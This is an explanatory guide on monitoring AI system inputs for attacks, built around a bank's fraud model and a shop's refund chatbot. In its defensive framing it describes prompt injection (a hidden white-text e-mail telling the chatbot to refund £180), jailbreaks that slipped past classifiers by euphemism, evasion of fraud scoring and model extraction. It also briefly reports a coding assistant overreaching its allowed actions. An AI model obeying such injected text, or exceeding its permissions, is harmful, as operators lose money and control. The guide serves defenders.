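# Monitoring the inputs of AI systems for attacks, and when to use a managed detection service

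## What is an input monitor, and what attacks is it meant to catch?

A deployed AI system processes a lot of data that its operator did not write, such as customers' prompts, e-mails from strangers, web pages and card payments submitted by shops. An *external input* is any data the system processes that someone outside the operator's control wrote or could have altered. Most external inputs are harmless, but some come from people who want the system to misbehave. An *input monitor* is software that inspects external inputs while the system runs and scores how likely each one is to be an attack. When the score is high enough, the monitor raises an alert or takes some action, such as holding the input until a person has looked at it.

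Intrusion detection systems have done a similar job on computer networks for decades. Attacks on AI systems can be harder to detect because they need not contain malicious code or break any rule about what a valid input looks like. An attack can be a polite paragraph in an e-mail or a card payment of £40. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection (instructions to a language model, hidden in something it reads) among the risks that set AI apart from other software.

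### Two systems

A bank might use a trained model to score payments for fraud, then block or delay those with high scores. For each payment, the model receives the amount, the time, the type of merchant, the recipient, the customer's device and location, and some account history. The payer chooses the amount, time and recipient, and can disguise the network connection used to determine the location. The merchant supplies its own category and description. A patient criminal can even influence the account history by behaving well for months. An attacker with stolen card details might keep each payment close to what the cardholder usually spends, so that the model scores it as ordinary.

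The model in this example already detects fraud. The input monitor has the narrower and harder task of catching payments that someone has shaped so that the fraud model gets them wrong. It isn't needed for clumsy thefts that the model catches by itself.

The other system is a shop's support chatbot that can issue refunds. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on huge amounts of text to understand and produce language. It reads customers' chat messages, e-mails and their attachments, and web pages such as a courier's tracking page. The customer controls the chat, but anyone who knows the support address can send an e-mail. Site owners control their web pages, but many let strangers add reviews or comments. An attacker might place text on such a page telling the chatbot to refund an order that does not qualify, and the customer whose question led the chatbot there may not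 know about the text.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to show how organisations can meet the Code. The guide works through a customer-service chatbot and a fraud-detection system much like these two. The chatbot calls a model that another company runs, whereas the company with the fraud system trains and hosts its own model. That difference determines how much of the model an operator can monitor.

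### The kinds of attack

In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, without changing the model itself. The disguised card payment is an example. Evasion differs from data poisoning, in which the attacker plants bad examples in the training data, usually long before a runtime monitor could check them. The two can overlap when a model keeps learning in use, because the inputs it receives later become training data. Sotiropoulos considers a fraud model of this sort for markets where fraud patterns change quickly.

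*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions and text from outsiders as one stream of words, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will keep them apart. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. For example, a customer might write that the refund policy has changed and the chatbot should now approve every refund. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads.

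A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a language model produce what its rules forbid. Getting the support chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is a jailbreak, while getting it to pay out a refund against the shop's instructions is prompt injection. A single message can do both, and people use the terms loosely. Sotiropoulos, for example, defines prompt injection broadly enough to include jailbreaks. The distinction still matters because it affects which channels a monitor has to cover. Jailbreaks mostly come from the user, but indirect injections come through channels that carry text the user didn't write, so a monitor that reads only the chat box will miss them.

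Some attacks consist of many inputs, none of which is suspicious alone. In *model extraction*, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model. In *model inversion and inference attacks*, the attacker uses the outputs to recover sensitive information about the training data or the users. A criminal might send the bank hundreds of small payments to learn which ones it declines, use the results to build a rough copy of the model, and then practice evasion attacks on that copy in private. A monitor that scores each payment separately is unlikely to catch this, because it needs a record of what each account, card or device has done before. Sotiropoulos suggests treating a spike in usage as a possible sign of extraction or reconnaissance, and the UK government asks developers who offer outside access to a model to apply controls such as query rate limits.

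How much these attacks matter depends on what the system does. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an organisation rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot that helps with recruitment, but a low risk for the same chatbot when it summarises internal documents. By that reasoning, the risk is near the top of the scale for a chatbot that can pay out money.

### What monitoring adds to the other defences

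Operators have two other main ways to deal with hostile inputs. One is to make the model itself harder to fool. In *adversarial training*, developers add attack examples with the correct answers to the training data, so that the model learns to resist them. This changes the model before anyone uses it, whereas a monitor inspects the traffic and leaves the model unchanged. Sotiropoulos gives an example of each approach. In one, a fraud team moves to a newer version of its base model because the supplier has trained it further against evasion. In the other, a chatbot team reads that attackers have started using emoticons to get past safety measures, and builds its own filters to detect and block those prompts. The chatbot team had little choice, since it does not own the model. A team can also change filters without waiting for a new model.

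The other approach is to limit what the system may do, so that a successful attack achieves little. Under the UK government's Code, developers and operators shall give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. Sotiropoulos adds two forms of human control. For actions with low or moderate impact, such as booking an appointment, his chatbot acts by itself and staff can cancel the action afterwards. For a feature that offers customers personalised packages, where a mistake carries high legal and reputational risk, an employee has to approve each package first. The shop could likewise process small refunds automatically and have staff approve large ones. Sotiropoulos also describes an organisation that switches off its chatbot's e-mail function after attackers abuse it through prompt injection. None of these measures involves recognising an attack, so a £30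 limit on automatic refunds, for example, holds even if nobody spots the injected text.

The main reason to monitor inputs is that some risk remains after the other measures. Adversarial training covers only the attacks that the developers thought of. Limiting a chatbot's permissions makes it less useful, and removing them all would make it useless. As long as it can refund £30, somebody can try to collect that refund many times, and the operator would want to know. The UK government asks developers and operators to keep monitoring their infrastructure, and warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

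Monitoring is also useful when a system has to keep running an old model. Sotiropoulos describes a fraud model running on legacy software that its owner cannot upgrade. The owner isolates the system on the network and adds intrusion detection and closer monitoring to make up for the missing updates.

### How to measure a detector

A monitor makes two kinds of mistakes, missing attacks and flagging harmless inputs. To see how these are measured, suppose that 1,000 inputs reach the chatbot and 100 of them are attacks.

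| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

- *Base rate* is the share of all inputs that are attacks: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- *Recall* is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- *False-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
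- *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks: 90 out of 135, or about 67%.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, which is one in twenty here. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, which is two in three here. Precision also depends on the mix of attacks and harmless traffic, so it falls when attacks become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. The 10% base rate here is deliberately high, to keep the counts readable.

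The operator chooses the *threshold*, the score above which the monitor raises an alert or takes action. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Recall, false-positive rate and precision therefore describe a detector at one particular threshold, while the base rate depends only on the traffic. A claim of 90% recall means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

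In live traffic, the operator can't see the whole table. Staff can calculate precision by reviewing the 135 flagged inputs to see which were attacks. But the ten missed attacks are mixed in with 855 harmless inputs, and nobody has a reason to review any of them. To estimate recall, the operator has to run the detector on labelled attacks or check a sample of the unflagged traffic by hand.

Someone also has to review the alerts. A *security operations centre* (SOC) is a team that does this and responds to attacks, often around the clock. A *managed detection service* is an outside provider that runs detection for a customer and may also review alerts and respond to them.

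### What official guidance asks for

The UK government published its Code on 31 January 2025. It is voluntary, and it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Principle 12 deals with monitoring, and only its opening provision is a requirement:

- 12.1: operators *shall* log system and user actions, to support compliance, the investigation of incidents and the repair of vulnerabilities.
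- 12.2: operators *should* analyse those logs to check that models still produce the desired outputs, and to detect anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour.
- 12.3: operators and developers *should* monitor the internal states of their systems where this could help them deal with security threats.
- 12.4: operators and developers *should* monitor performance over time, so that they notice sudden or gradual changes that could affect security.

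An operator could follow all four without scoring an input before the model acts on it. Logs are mainly a record for later. The nearest thing to a recommendation for an input monitor is in Sotiropoulos's guide, under a different provision, 3.2, on threats that developers cannot resolve. He advises the developers of the fraud model to tell operators about the remaining evasion risk, so that operators can develop real-time monitoring of inputs for suspicious patterns. For a chatbot that summarises documents, he advises warning operators about indirect prompt injection so that they can check and review PDFs.

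Under Principle 12, he advises the fraud model's operator to log access attempts, predictions and flagged transactions. An alert goes off if the model suddenly flags an unusually high number of payments, and staff then investigate whether the cause is a change in the data, a drifting model or an attacker. The operator also tracks how much weight the model gives to features such as amount, location and merchant type. A sudden drop in the weight of location could mean that fraudsters have started to hide where they are, for instance with VPNs, which route a connection through another place. The operator uses statistical tests to detect *drift*, a gradual shift in the data that reaches the model.

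The alert on a surge of flagged payments would miss a successful evasion attack, which makes fraudulent payments look ordinary so that the model flags fewer of them. Sotiropoulos suggests tracking prediction accuracy to detect evasion, but a bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, after the money has gone. The real-time check on inputs under provision 3.2 is meant for this case.

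He recommends less for the chatbot, including an alert when failed queries pass a threshold and tracking how often conversations need a human. He lists no action for internal states, because another company operates the model, or for drift, because nobody trains the model on users' prompts. The first reason is sound, but the second is less convincing if the operator also runs an input monitor. The wording of attacks and the ordinary traffic can both change while the model stays fixed, and a detector tuned on last year's messages may then do worse. He also advises against logging full prompts and responses unless the operator has anonymised them or needs them for troubleshooting. That protects customers, but an investigator may then have a timestamp and a session number without the text that caused the trouble.

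Singapore's approach is looser. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) cover a system's whole life and address both classical risks, such as attacks through suppliers, and adversarial machine learning. The agency describes the companion guide as a non-prescriptive collection of practical measures from industry and academia, and plans to update both documents as the field changes. Sotiropoulos refers readers to the companion guide's chapter on operations and maintenance for help with logging.

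The UK Code has since become the basis of a European standard. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, first turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then put it through a formal vote and consultation with national standards bodies. According to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), the resulting standard, EN 304 223, was adopted on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. ETSI (2026) announced it on 14 January. Like the Code, it has thirteen principles, and Principle 12 is still about monitoring the system's behaviour. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as support for the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act and mentions a mapping to Singapore's guidelines.

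In its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the UK government committed to updating the Code and the guide to mirror ETSI's versions. In January, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) said the update would come "soon". An operator working from the 2025 wording should check it against ETSI's EN 304 223.

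## How is a real-time monitor built into a running system?

To score inputs before the model acts on them, an operator has to put the monitor somewhere on their path to the model.

### One e-mail, from arrival to outcome

The e-mail reaches the support address at 14:02. In the visible text, the sender complains about a broken coffee machine and asks for a refund. Underneath, in white letters on a white background, the sender has written that the refund policy has changed and the assistant should refund £180 without asking for a photo.

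The monitor must get a copy of the message before the chatbot reads it, so the shop's mail software puts new messages in a queue, and the chatbot can open only those the monitor has released. The monitor then records that the message came from outside the company, through the support mailbox, from an address that matches no customer account. This record has to stay with the text because the same words can be ordinary or suspicious depending on who sent them. "Approve the refund" is suspicious in a stranger's e-mail but not in a note from the shop's refunds manager, and the wording alone doesn't show which is which once the application has pasted both into a prompt.

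Next, the monitor converts the message to a standard form. It decodes the formatting, extracts the text of any attachments and replaces look-alike characters with normal ones. The conversion has to keep the white text. If the monitor's converter drops it and the chatbot's converter keeps it, the monitor scores a harmless complaint while the chatbot reads an attack. The simplest way to avoid this is to give the chatbot the same converted text that the monitor scored.

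A detector scores the text at, say, 0.93 out of 1. The shop has decided to hold any outside e-mail that scores above 0.8, so the monitor keeps this one from the chatbot, sends a standard acknowledgement and queues the message for an employee. Choosing such responses in advance is part of the "monitor use" control in *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, a free AI security guide from the non-profit OWASP foundation. Under that control, an operator can set rules that sort events into those that need no action, those that trigger an automatic response (filtering, slowing or blocking) and those that a person has to investigate.

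The monitor writes a log entry with the message's identifier, its origin, the score, the threshold, the detector's version and the action taken. The next morning an employee opens the e-mail, finds the white text and labels it an attack. The shop needs labels like this one to calculate the monitor's precision.

Messages that the monitor released need labels too, and those labels are harder to get. Suppose this e-mail had scored 0.6 and gone through, and a week later an accountant noticed a refund with no photo. She could trace it to the e-mail only if the refund record included the message's identifier. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) describe a method for building monitors whose last step is to keep records of the running system, so that operators can find the failures their monitors missed and adjust the monitors.

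### What changes for a payment

A card payment goes through the same steps in a fraction of a second, but the input is a set of separate fields instead of text. Felipe Almeida describes the usual steps in an article for the digital bank Nubank. A customer's action sends data to the bank's services, which turn it into *features*, the numbers and categories the model takes as input. One feature might be the amount compared with what the customer usually spends. The model returns a score, a separate *decision layer* turns the score into an approval or refusal, and the answer goes back to the customer.

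The bank has to record the origin of each field, because outsiders control some fields more than others. Almeida advises teams to learn which features users can control and whether each one raises or lowers the score. A monitor could then check more closely any payment that seems safe only because of features the payer controls.

No employee can review a payment while the cardholder stands at the till. The bank can approve it, decline it or ask the cardholder to confirm it in an app. The bank may not learn the true outcome until weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the charge. A declined payment may never get a label, because nobody finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it.

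Because labels arrive so slowly, the bank also needs alarms that don't depend on them. Almeida's example alarm goes off when the share of card purchases denied in the last six hours is more than 20% below the same figure a week earlier. It can catch fraudsters who have found a way to get payments through that the bank used to decline, which Sotiropoulos's alert on a surge of flagged payments would miss. It would still miss a small group of new fraudsters. If the bank normally denies 1,000 of 50,000 purchases, 500 additional successful frauds would lower the denial rate only from 2% to 1.98%.

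### Where the checks can sit

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend listing every route by which data enters or moves through a system, then monitoring those where a threat is realistic. Monitoring everything would cost too much, but monitoring only one route may not be enough. They cite work in which certain images, sent with a text prompt, jailbroke models that could process both images and text. The shop's chatbot has four obvious places for a check.

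A *network gateway* sits between the internet and the application. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* describes one that scans the whole body of a request when it doesn't recognise the format. A gateway covers every web request without changing the chatbot's code, and it can count requests from one address. But the signals in Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* come from the prompt in the incoming request. The shop's e-mails arrive through a mail server, and the chatbot fetches the courier's tracking page itself, so neither would pass through a gateway in front of the chat window. A second gateway, between the chatbot and the rented model, would receive the full prompt, but with the outsiders' text already mixed into the shop's own.

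A check *in the application* can use what the shop knows about the customer, such as past orders and earlier messages. But if it runs only once, when the customer's message arrives, it misses whatever the model reads afterwards. It can miss more when several models share the work. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes software in which input checks run only for the first model-driven program, or *agent*, in a chain. OpenAI therefore advises developers who need checks around every tool call to put them next to the tool that has the side effect. For the shop, that means checking in the refund function itself that the order exists and the amount is within the limit.

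A check can also run *before each document or tool result enters the model*. This is the natural place to look for indirect prompt injection, because the outside text is still separate and its source is known. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check in a coding assistant that reads files and runs commands. A detector scans web pages, files and command output before the assistant's model receives them. If something looks like an injection, the detector adds a warning to the model's context but lets the text through, so the defence still depends on the model acting on the warning. For that reason, a separate classifier judges the riskier actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but no tool results, so text on a hostile web page cannot directly influence it. Checking documents one at a time can also miss an attack split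 across two pages.

Finally, a check can sit *inside the model*. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which a small detector can read. The detector covers the whole prompt and the answer so far, but not the customer's account history unless that is in the prompt. Only someone who runs the model can install such a detector, so the bank could build one, but the shop would have to rely on its supplier.

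### Holding a request or checking alongside it

A *blocking* check holds the input until the score is ready. A *parallel* check runs while the model works and either interrupts it or raises an alert afterwards. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding some wasted work.

The same choice arises for the model's answers. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's Bedrock service. In the default mode, the service holds back each piece of an answer until it has scanned it. In the other, it sends each piece immediately and scans it in the background, so the user may read something inappropriate before the service blocks it. A late block does more damage with refunds, because the money may already be gone.

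The shop can use different modes for different steps, letting the model read a chat message and draft a reply while the check runs, and holding only the refund until the score arrives. This is safe as long as reading and drafting have no effects outside the system. If the model can fetch web addresses, for example, an injected instruction could make it send customer data to an attacker's site before the check finishes.

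The time available for a check depends on how soon the system must respond. The budget below uses assumed figures, in milliseconds, for a chat message whose reply should begin within two seconds and a card payment that the bank must approve or decline within 200 milliseconds.

| Step | Chat message | Card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Network and routing | 150 | 30 |
| Conversion or feature calculation | 50 | 60 |
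| Cheap check | 30 | 10 |
| Order lookup or decision rules | 250 | 20 |
| Main model | 900 | 20 |
| Total | 1,380 | 140 |
| Time left | 620 | 60 |

A second language model that needs 500 milliseconds to examine a suspicious message is fast enough for the chat but too slow for the payment. The bank would have to run any check that slow after approving the payment, or ask the cardholder to confirm so that the check has time to finish. Nobody expects a reply to an e-mail within seconds, so the shop has little reason to release one before the monitor has scored it.

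An operator with several checks can save time by running them at the same time. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for independent checks, but warns of errors when a check rewrites the input. For example, one check might delete a customer's card number while another is still reading the original text.

### When the monitor itself fails

The monitor will eventually crash or exceed its time limit. When that happens, a system that *fails open* lets the input through unchecked, while one that *fails closed* blocks it. For AI agents that do authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if the review of an action times out or becomes unavailable.

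Failing closed is sensible for actions that can do serious harm, but a bank that did so for every payment would decline all its customers' cards during an outage. Failing open is also risky, because an attacker may be able to cause the failure. An e-mail with an enormous attachment might keep the converter busy until the monitor times out, and the monitor would then release the message it should have held. It is safer to treat a timeout on a single input as suspicious and to fail open only during outages that affect all traffic.

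The operator can also decide separately for each type of action what happens when the monitor is down. The chatbot could keep answering questions about opening hours while refunds wait in a queue. The bank could approve small payments from known devices and ask for confirmation of the rest. To switch quickly to stricter rules, it could use what Almeida calls feature flags, on-off conditions in the code that staff can change without releasing a new version of the software. He suggests them for tightening decision thresholds during an attack, and they would work in an outage too.

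Whatever the rule, the log needs to mark unchecked inputs differently from those checked and found harmless, so that staff can later score the inputs that passed during an outage. OpenAI's guardrails library, for instance, has a setting that raises an error when a check fails to run, and it handles detected violations separately.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

Accurate detectors tend to be slow and expensive. Many operators therefore use two stages, in which a cheap check screens all inputs and passes only the suspicious ones to a costly check. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per request, the costly one *c*₂, and the cheap check passes on a share *p* of the traffic, then

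average cost per request = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

If the cheap check costs 0.02p per request, the expensive one costs 0.4p, and 5% of requests go on to the expensive check, the average cost per request is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.04p, or £400 for a million requests. Running the expensive check on all of them would cost £4,000.

The first check, which uses less compute, can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm at this stage only triggers the second check, not a refusal. But it must miss few attacks, because the second check runs only on inputs that the first one flags. If the first check catches 95% of attacks and the second confirms 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%.

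Anthropic's coding assistant shows the size of this loss. Its action classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at length only about the actions it flags. The extra reasoning cut the false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases, which were overreach by the assistant itself, not attacks. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

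Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its Claude models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this design added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers also learned to exploit the separation between the two classifiers, for example by having the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings" so that the output looked innocent by itself.

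In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed that gap with a classifier that reads the output together with the input, but it used 50% more compute than the old pair. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which used about a third as much compute and passed on about 10% of traffic to the larger one. By the formula above, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so passing on less traffic would have saved little, and saving more would have required a first check that used less compute.

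They found one in the model's own activations. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. In the paper's worked example it needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), against roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model. In the final system the probe screens all exchanges, and when it escalates one, the system combines the probe's score with that of a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs:

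| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is very large. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute used if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less compute, since the classifier would still need the same amount.

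The new design's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the old design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it (0.050%, down from 0.073%). Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38% of the original study. The two designs in between refused even less than the new one. The 0.05% comes from a month of *shadow deployment* on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. The 0.05% also counts any real attacks among the refusals, so the rate for harmless queries may be slightly lower.

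Most shops would accept one refusal in 2,000, but a shop that uses the same design may not get that rate. Few of its customers write about nerve agents, but many write about refunds, as do its attackers. The shop will have to measure its own error rates.

### What to keep for investigators, and what it costs in privacy

If the £180 refund goes out after all, an investigator will want to know what the model read, where it came from, which versions of the model and the detector were running, and what the chatbot did next. OWASP's list of what a log may include covers all of this: the input and the detection signals, the model and prompt versions, the output, any filtering or blocking, and each tool call with its arguments and whether a person approved it. OWASP also recommends tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes. A language model can answer the same input differently each time,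 so the signed record has to link the input, the model's version and settings, and the output.

Storing all this text creates a privacy problem, because support e-mails contain home addresses, bank details and sometimes medical reasons for returning a product. A complete log would be a second copy of everything customers have written, open to a different group of staff and attractive to thieves. Sotiropoulos advises leaving out full prompts and responses unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting, which avoids most of this problem. In his example, the chatbot's operator logs metadata instead and keeps it for a year in encrypted storage that only authorised staff can open. Some commercial products can keep far more. For example, Cloudflare sells a log mode that stores the full body of each request next to the detection results.

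For documents that a chatbot retrieves, OWASP suggests storing identifiers and *hashes* instead of the text. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and any change to the text gives a different code. This works well for the white-text e-mail, because the original is still in the mailbox and the investigator can check that it matches the hash. It works badly for the courier's tracking page, because an attacker can delete the injected comment an hour later. The investigator can then tell from the hash that the page has changed, but can't recover what it said.

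A reasonable compromise is for the shop to log metadata and hashes for every input and keep the full text only of flagged inputs, encrypted, for perhaps 30 days. Investigators need to be able to suspend deletion, as OWASP also recommends, or the evidence may be deleted before they finish. The shop would also want to keep a small random sample of unflagged messages to estimate recall. Troubleshooting is a weaker justification for keeping these messages, so the shop should anonymise them first.

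The bank has less choice, because financial regulations set how long it must keep transaction records. It should also store the feature values used for each decision. The customer's average spending, for example, will have changed by the time a dispute arrives, so an investigator who recalculates it may get a different score from the one used to approve the payment.

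## Which signals show that an input is an attack?

A detector can use many methods to score how suspicious an input is, and the choice depends on the kind of data and on how much of the protected model the operator can see. For images, sensor readings and payment records, it can measure how unusual an input is, or how much the model's answer changes when the input changes slightly. For text, it can use anything from a list of suspicious phrases to a second language model that checks every message. To catch attacks made up of many ordinary-looking queries, a detector must keep a record of earlier queries.

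Every detection method gives false alarms on its own kind of *hard benign input*, a harmless input that resembles an attack. For example, a holiday abroad can set off one detector, and a long product code can set off another.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. An AUC of 100% means every attack scores higher than every harmless input, and 50% is no better than guessing. Because the AUC measures only the ranking, an operator can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold.

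### Distance from normal data

The simplest signal is that an input looks unlike normal ones. The detector keeps a sample of normal inputs, usually the training data, and measures how far each new input lies from them. For records such as payments, one of the measures that OWASP recommends is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which allows for features that tend to rise and fall together. Take two features with values *a* and *b*, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. The distance from the average payment is then

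*D* = √((*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²))

Suppose that *a* is the amount, *b* is how expensive the merchant usually is, and *ρ* is 0.8. A large payment at an expensive restaurant (*a* = 2, *b* = 2) has a distance of 2.1. The same amount at a newsagent's (*a* = 2, *b* = −2) has a distance of 6.3. Straight-line distance would be 2.8 for both, so it would not show that the payment at the newsagent's is more unusual.

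Other types of data need different measures. For photographs, OWASP suggests comparing visual structure, and for audio it suggests a measure that corrects for shifts in timing. The audio measure would also suit many sensor readings.

A detector that measures how far an input is from normal ones takes little computation and needs no access to the protected model. It tends to flag anything new, such as a customer's first payment abroad or the purchase of a car. It is poorly suited to evasion attacks, because attackers design them to look normal. For example, a fraudster can reduce the measured distance by keeping each payment close to the cardholder's usual spending. OWASP warns that detecting unusual inputs is often ineffective against evasion for this reason, although a visible patch stuck onto an image may still stand out.

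One response is to measure distance inside the model, where a tiny change to an image may have a large effect. A *kernel density* detector stores the output of the model's last hidden layer for every training image, then estimates how densely those points surround the output for a new image. This requires access to the model's internals and a lot of storage. In *VisionGuard*, Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested such a detector on ImageNet, a public collection of over a million labelled photographs. Extracting the points took about 36 hours, and storing them took 4.8 GB. The detector's AUC was 43% to 55%, about the same as guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images, its AUC was 81% to 97%, though Kantaros and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found that it performed poorly there too.

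*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports AUCs of only 51% to 73% on CIFAR-10 for two detectors that compare an input with its nearest stored neighbours. Both groups were testing rivals to their own methods, so they had little reason to optimise those rivals, but the results are weak enough that an operator shouldn't rely on stored neighbours alone.

Newer statistical tests seem to do better. *USAD* (2026) bases its tests on the model's uncertainty and reports perfect or near-perfect detection of every attack tested on one large image model trained on ImageNet. An older test detected one of those attacks only 69% of the time when the changes to the image were small.

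### Consistency under transformation

A detector can also change the input slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. Many attacks on image models depend on a precise pattern of tiny changes to the pixels. Light compression disturbs that pattern but leaves the objects easy to recognise, so it often changes the model's answer for an attack but has little effect on its answer for a harmless photo.

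Kantaros and colleagues built a real-time detector on this idea in 2020. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image *x* and record its output *g*(*x*), the probability it gives to each class.
2. Compress *x* lightly as a JPEG to get *x*′.
3. Run the model on *x*′ and record *g*(*x*′).
4. Calculate the difference *J* between the two outputs.
5. Flag the image if *J* is at or above a threshold *τ*.

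They measure the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

The result depends on the order of *p* and *q*, so *J* is the smaller of *D*(*g*(*x*), *g*(*x*′)) and *D*(*g*(*x*′), *g*(*x*)).

Suppose the shop uses an image model to check photos of broken goods. An attacker alters a photo of an intact coffee machine until the model gives "broken" a probability of 0.90. After compression the probability drops to 0.15, which makes *J* about 1.4. For an unaltered photo of a broken machine, the probability might drop from 0.98 to 0.97, which makes *J* about 0.002.

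The operator needs the model's probabilities and permission to run it twice, but doesn't need access to its internals. The method therefore works on a hosted model if the supplier returns probabilities. It stores no data, and a check took 0.08 seconds on average for an ImageNet photo. With a single compression setting, the AUC was between 86% and nearly 100% on ImageNet and between 77% and 94% on CIFAR-10. On small images of handwritten digits, it fell as low as 57% for some attacks. Using rotation or reduced colour depth as the transformation gave poor results.

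For these figures, Kantaros and colleagues expected the detector to flag unaltered images that the model got wrong, which were about a quarter of the test images for their ImageNet model. A shop would call most of those alarms false, so by its count the AUC would probably be lower. The method has trouble with benign photos that the model is already unsure about, such as a badly lit picture of an unusual product. Random noise, like that from dust on a lens, caused few problems as long as the model still classified the photo correctly.

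An attacker who knows about the check can search for changes that survive compression. Kantaros and colleagues suggest picking the transformation at random each time. In preliminary tests, this kept the drop in AUC to 2–5% when the attacker's estimate of *J* was far off. They also argue that such attacks are too slow for real-time settings, since one method took over 16 seconds per image even without a detector to fool. That argument is reasonable for a camera on a moving car, but not for the shop, where a customer who wants to cheat can spend hours on one photo.

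*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur and Kantaros, 2023) extends the detector to video and to physical attacks, such as stickers on a road sign. This version takes a majority vote over many frames, so one odd frame doesn't necessarily raise an alarm.

### Newer consistency checks

Later detectors use more transformations and more ways of measuring the change. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) describes one that removes noise from the image and compares the model's predictions before and after. It adds that giving the model only cleaned images makes it less accurate on harmless ones. A detector avoids this loss of accuracy because the model still answers from the original image. *AEGIS* (2026) criticises most transformation-based detectors for relying on a few measures of instability without checking whether the image's content makes sense. They could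 therefore miss an attack that coherently changes what the image seems to show.

Yun and colleagues let the detector learn its transformations. Each one starts as no change at all, and training on harmless images adjusts it until it alters the model's internal features while leaving the output stable. For a new image, the detector compares the two kinds of change:

score = average of ln(*H* × Δoutput / Δfeatures)

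Here *H* measures the model's uncertainty, and the average covers the learned transformations, of which there are about one to six. The full formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The score is high when a small change inside the model comes with a large change in its answer.

They combine this with a second check that doesn't transform the image. Small networks, trained on harmless images, reconstruct the model's middle layers from its last hidden layer. An attack often causes a sudden jump between two layers, so the reconstruction has large errors at a few layers. When Yun and colleagues compared original images with altered copies, at least one layer moved beyond its normal range in 88% of attacks and 4% of harmless edits such as cropping and flipping.

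On ImageNet, the combined detector had an AUC between 91% and nearly 100%, depending on the attack. An operator can use it without any examples of attacks, but needs access to the model's internals. The detector added 1.5 times the parameters of the small model tested, compared with 12 times for an earlier detector built on a separate pretrained model. It also tends to flag harmless images that differ from those used to set its threshold.

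The detector did much worse against attackers who knew how it worked. At a 5% false-positive rate, attacks either failed to fool the model or were detected on only 21–23% of the images. That figure rose to over 93% when the model had also gone through adversarial training. This is good evidence for using such a detector with adversarial training rather than as a substitute for it.

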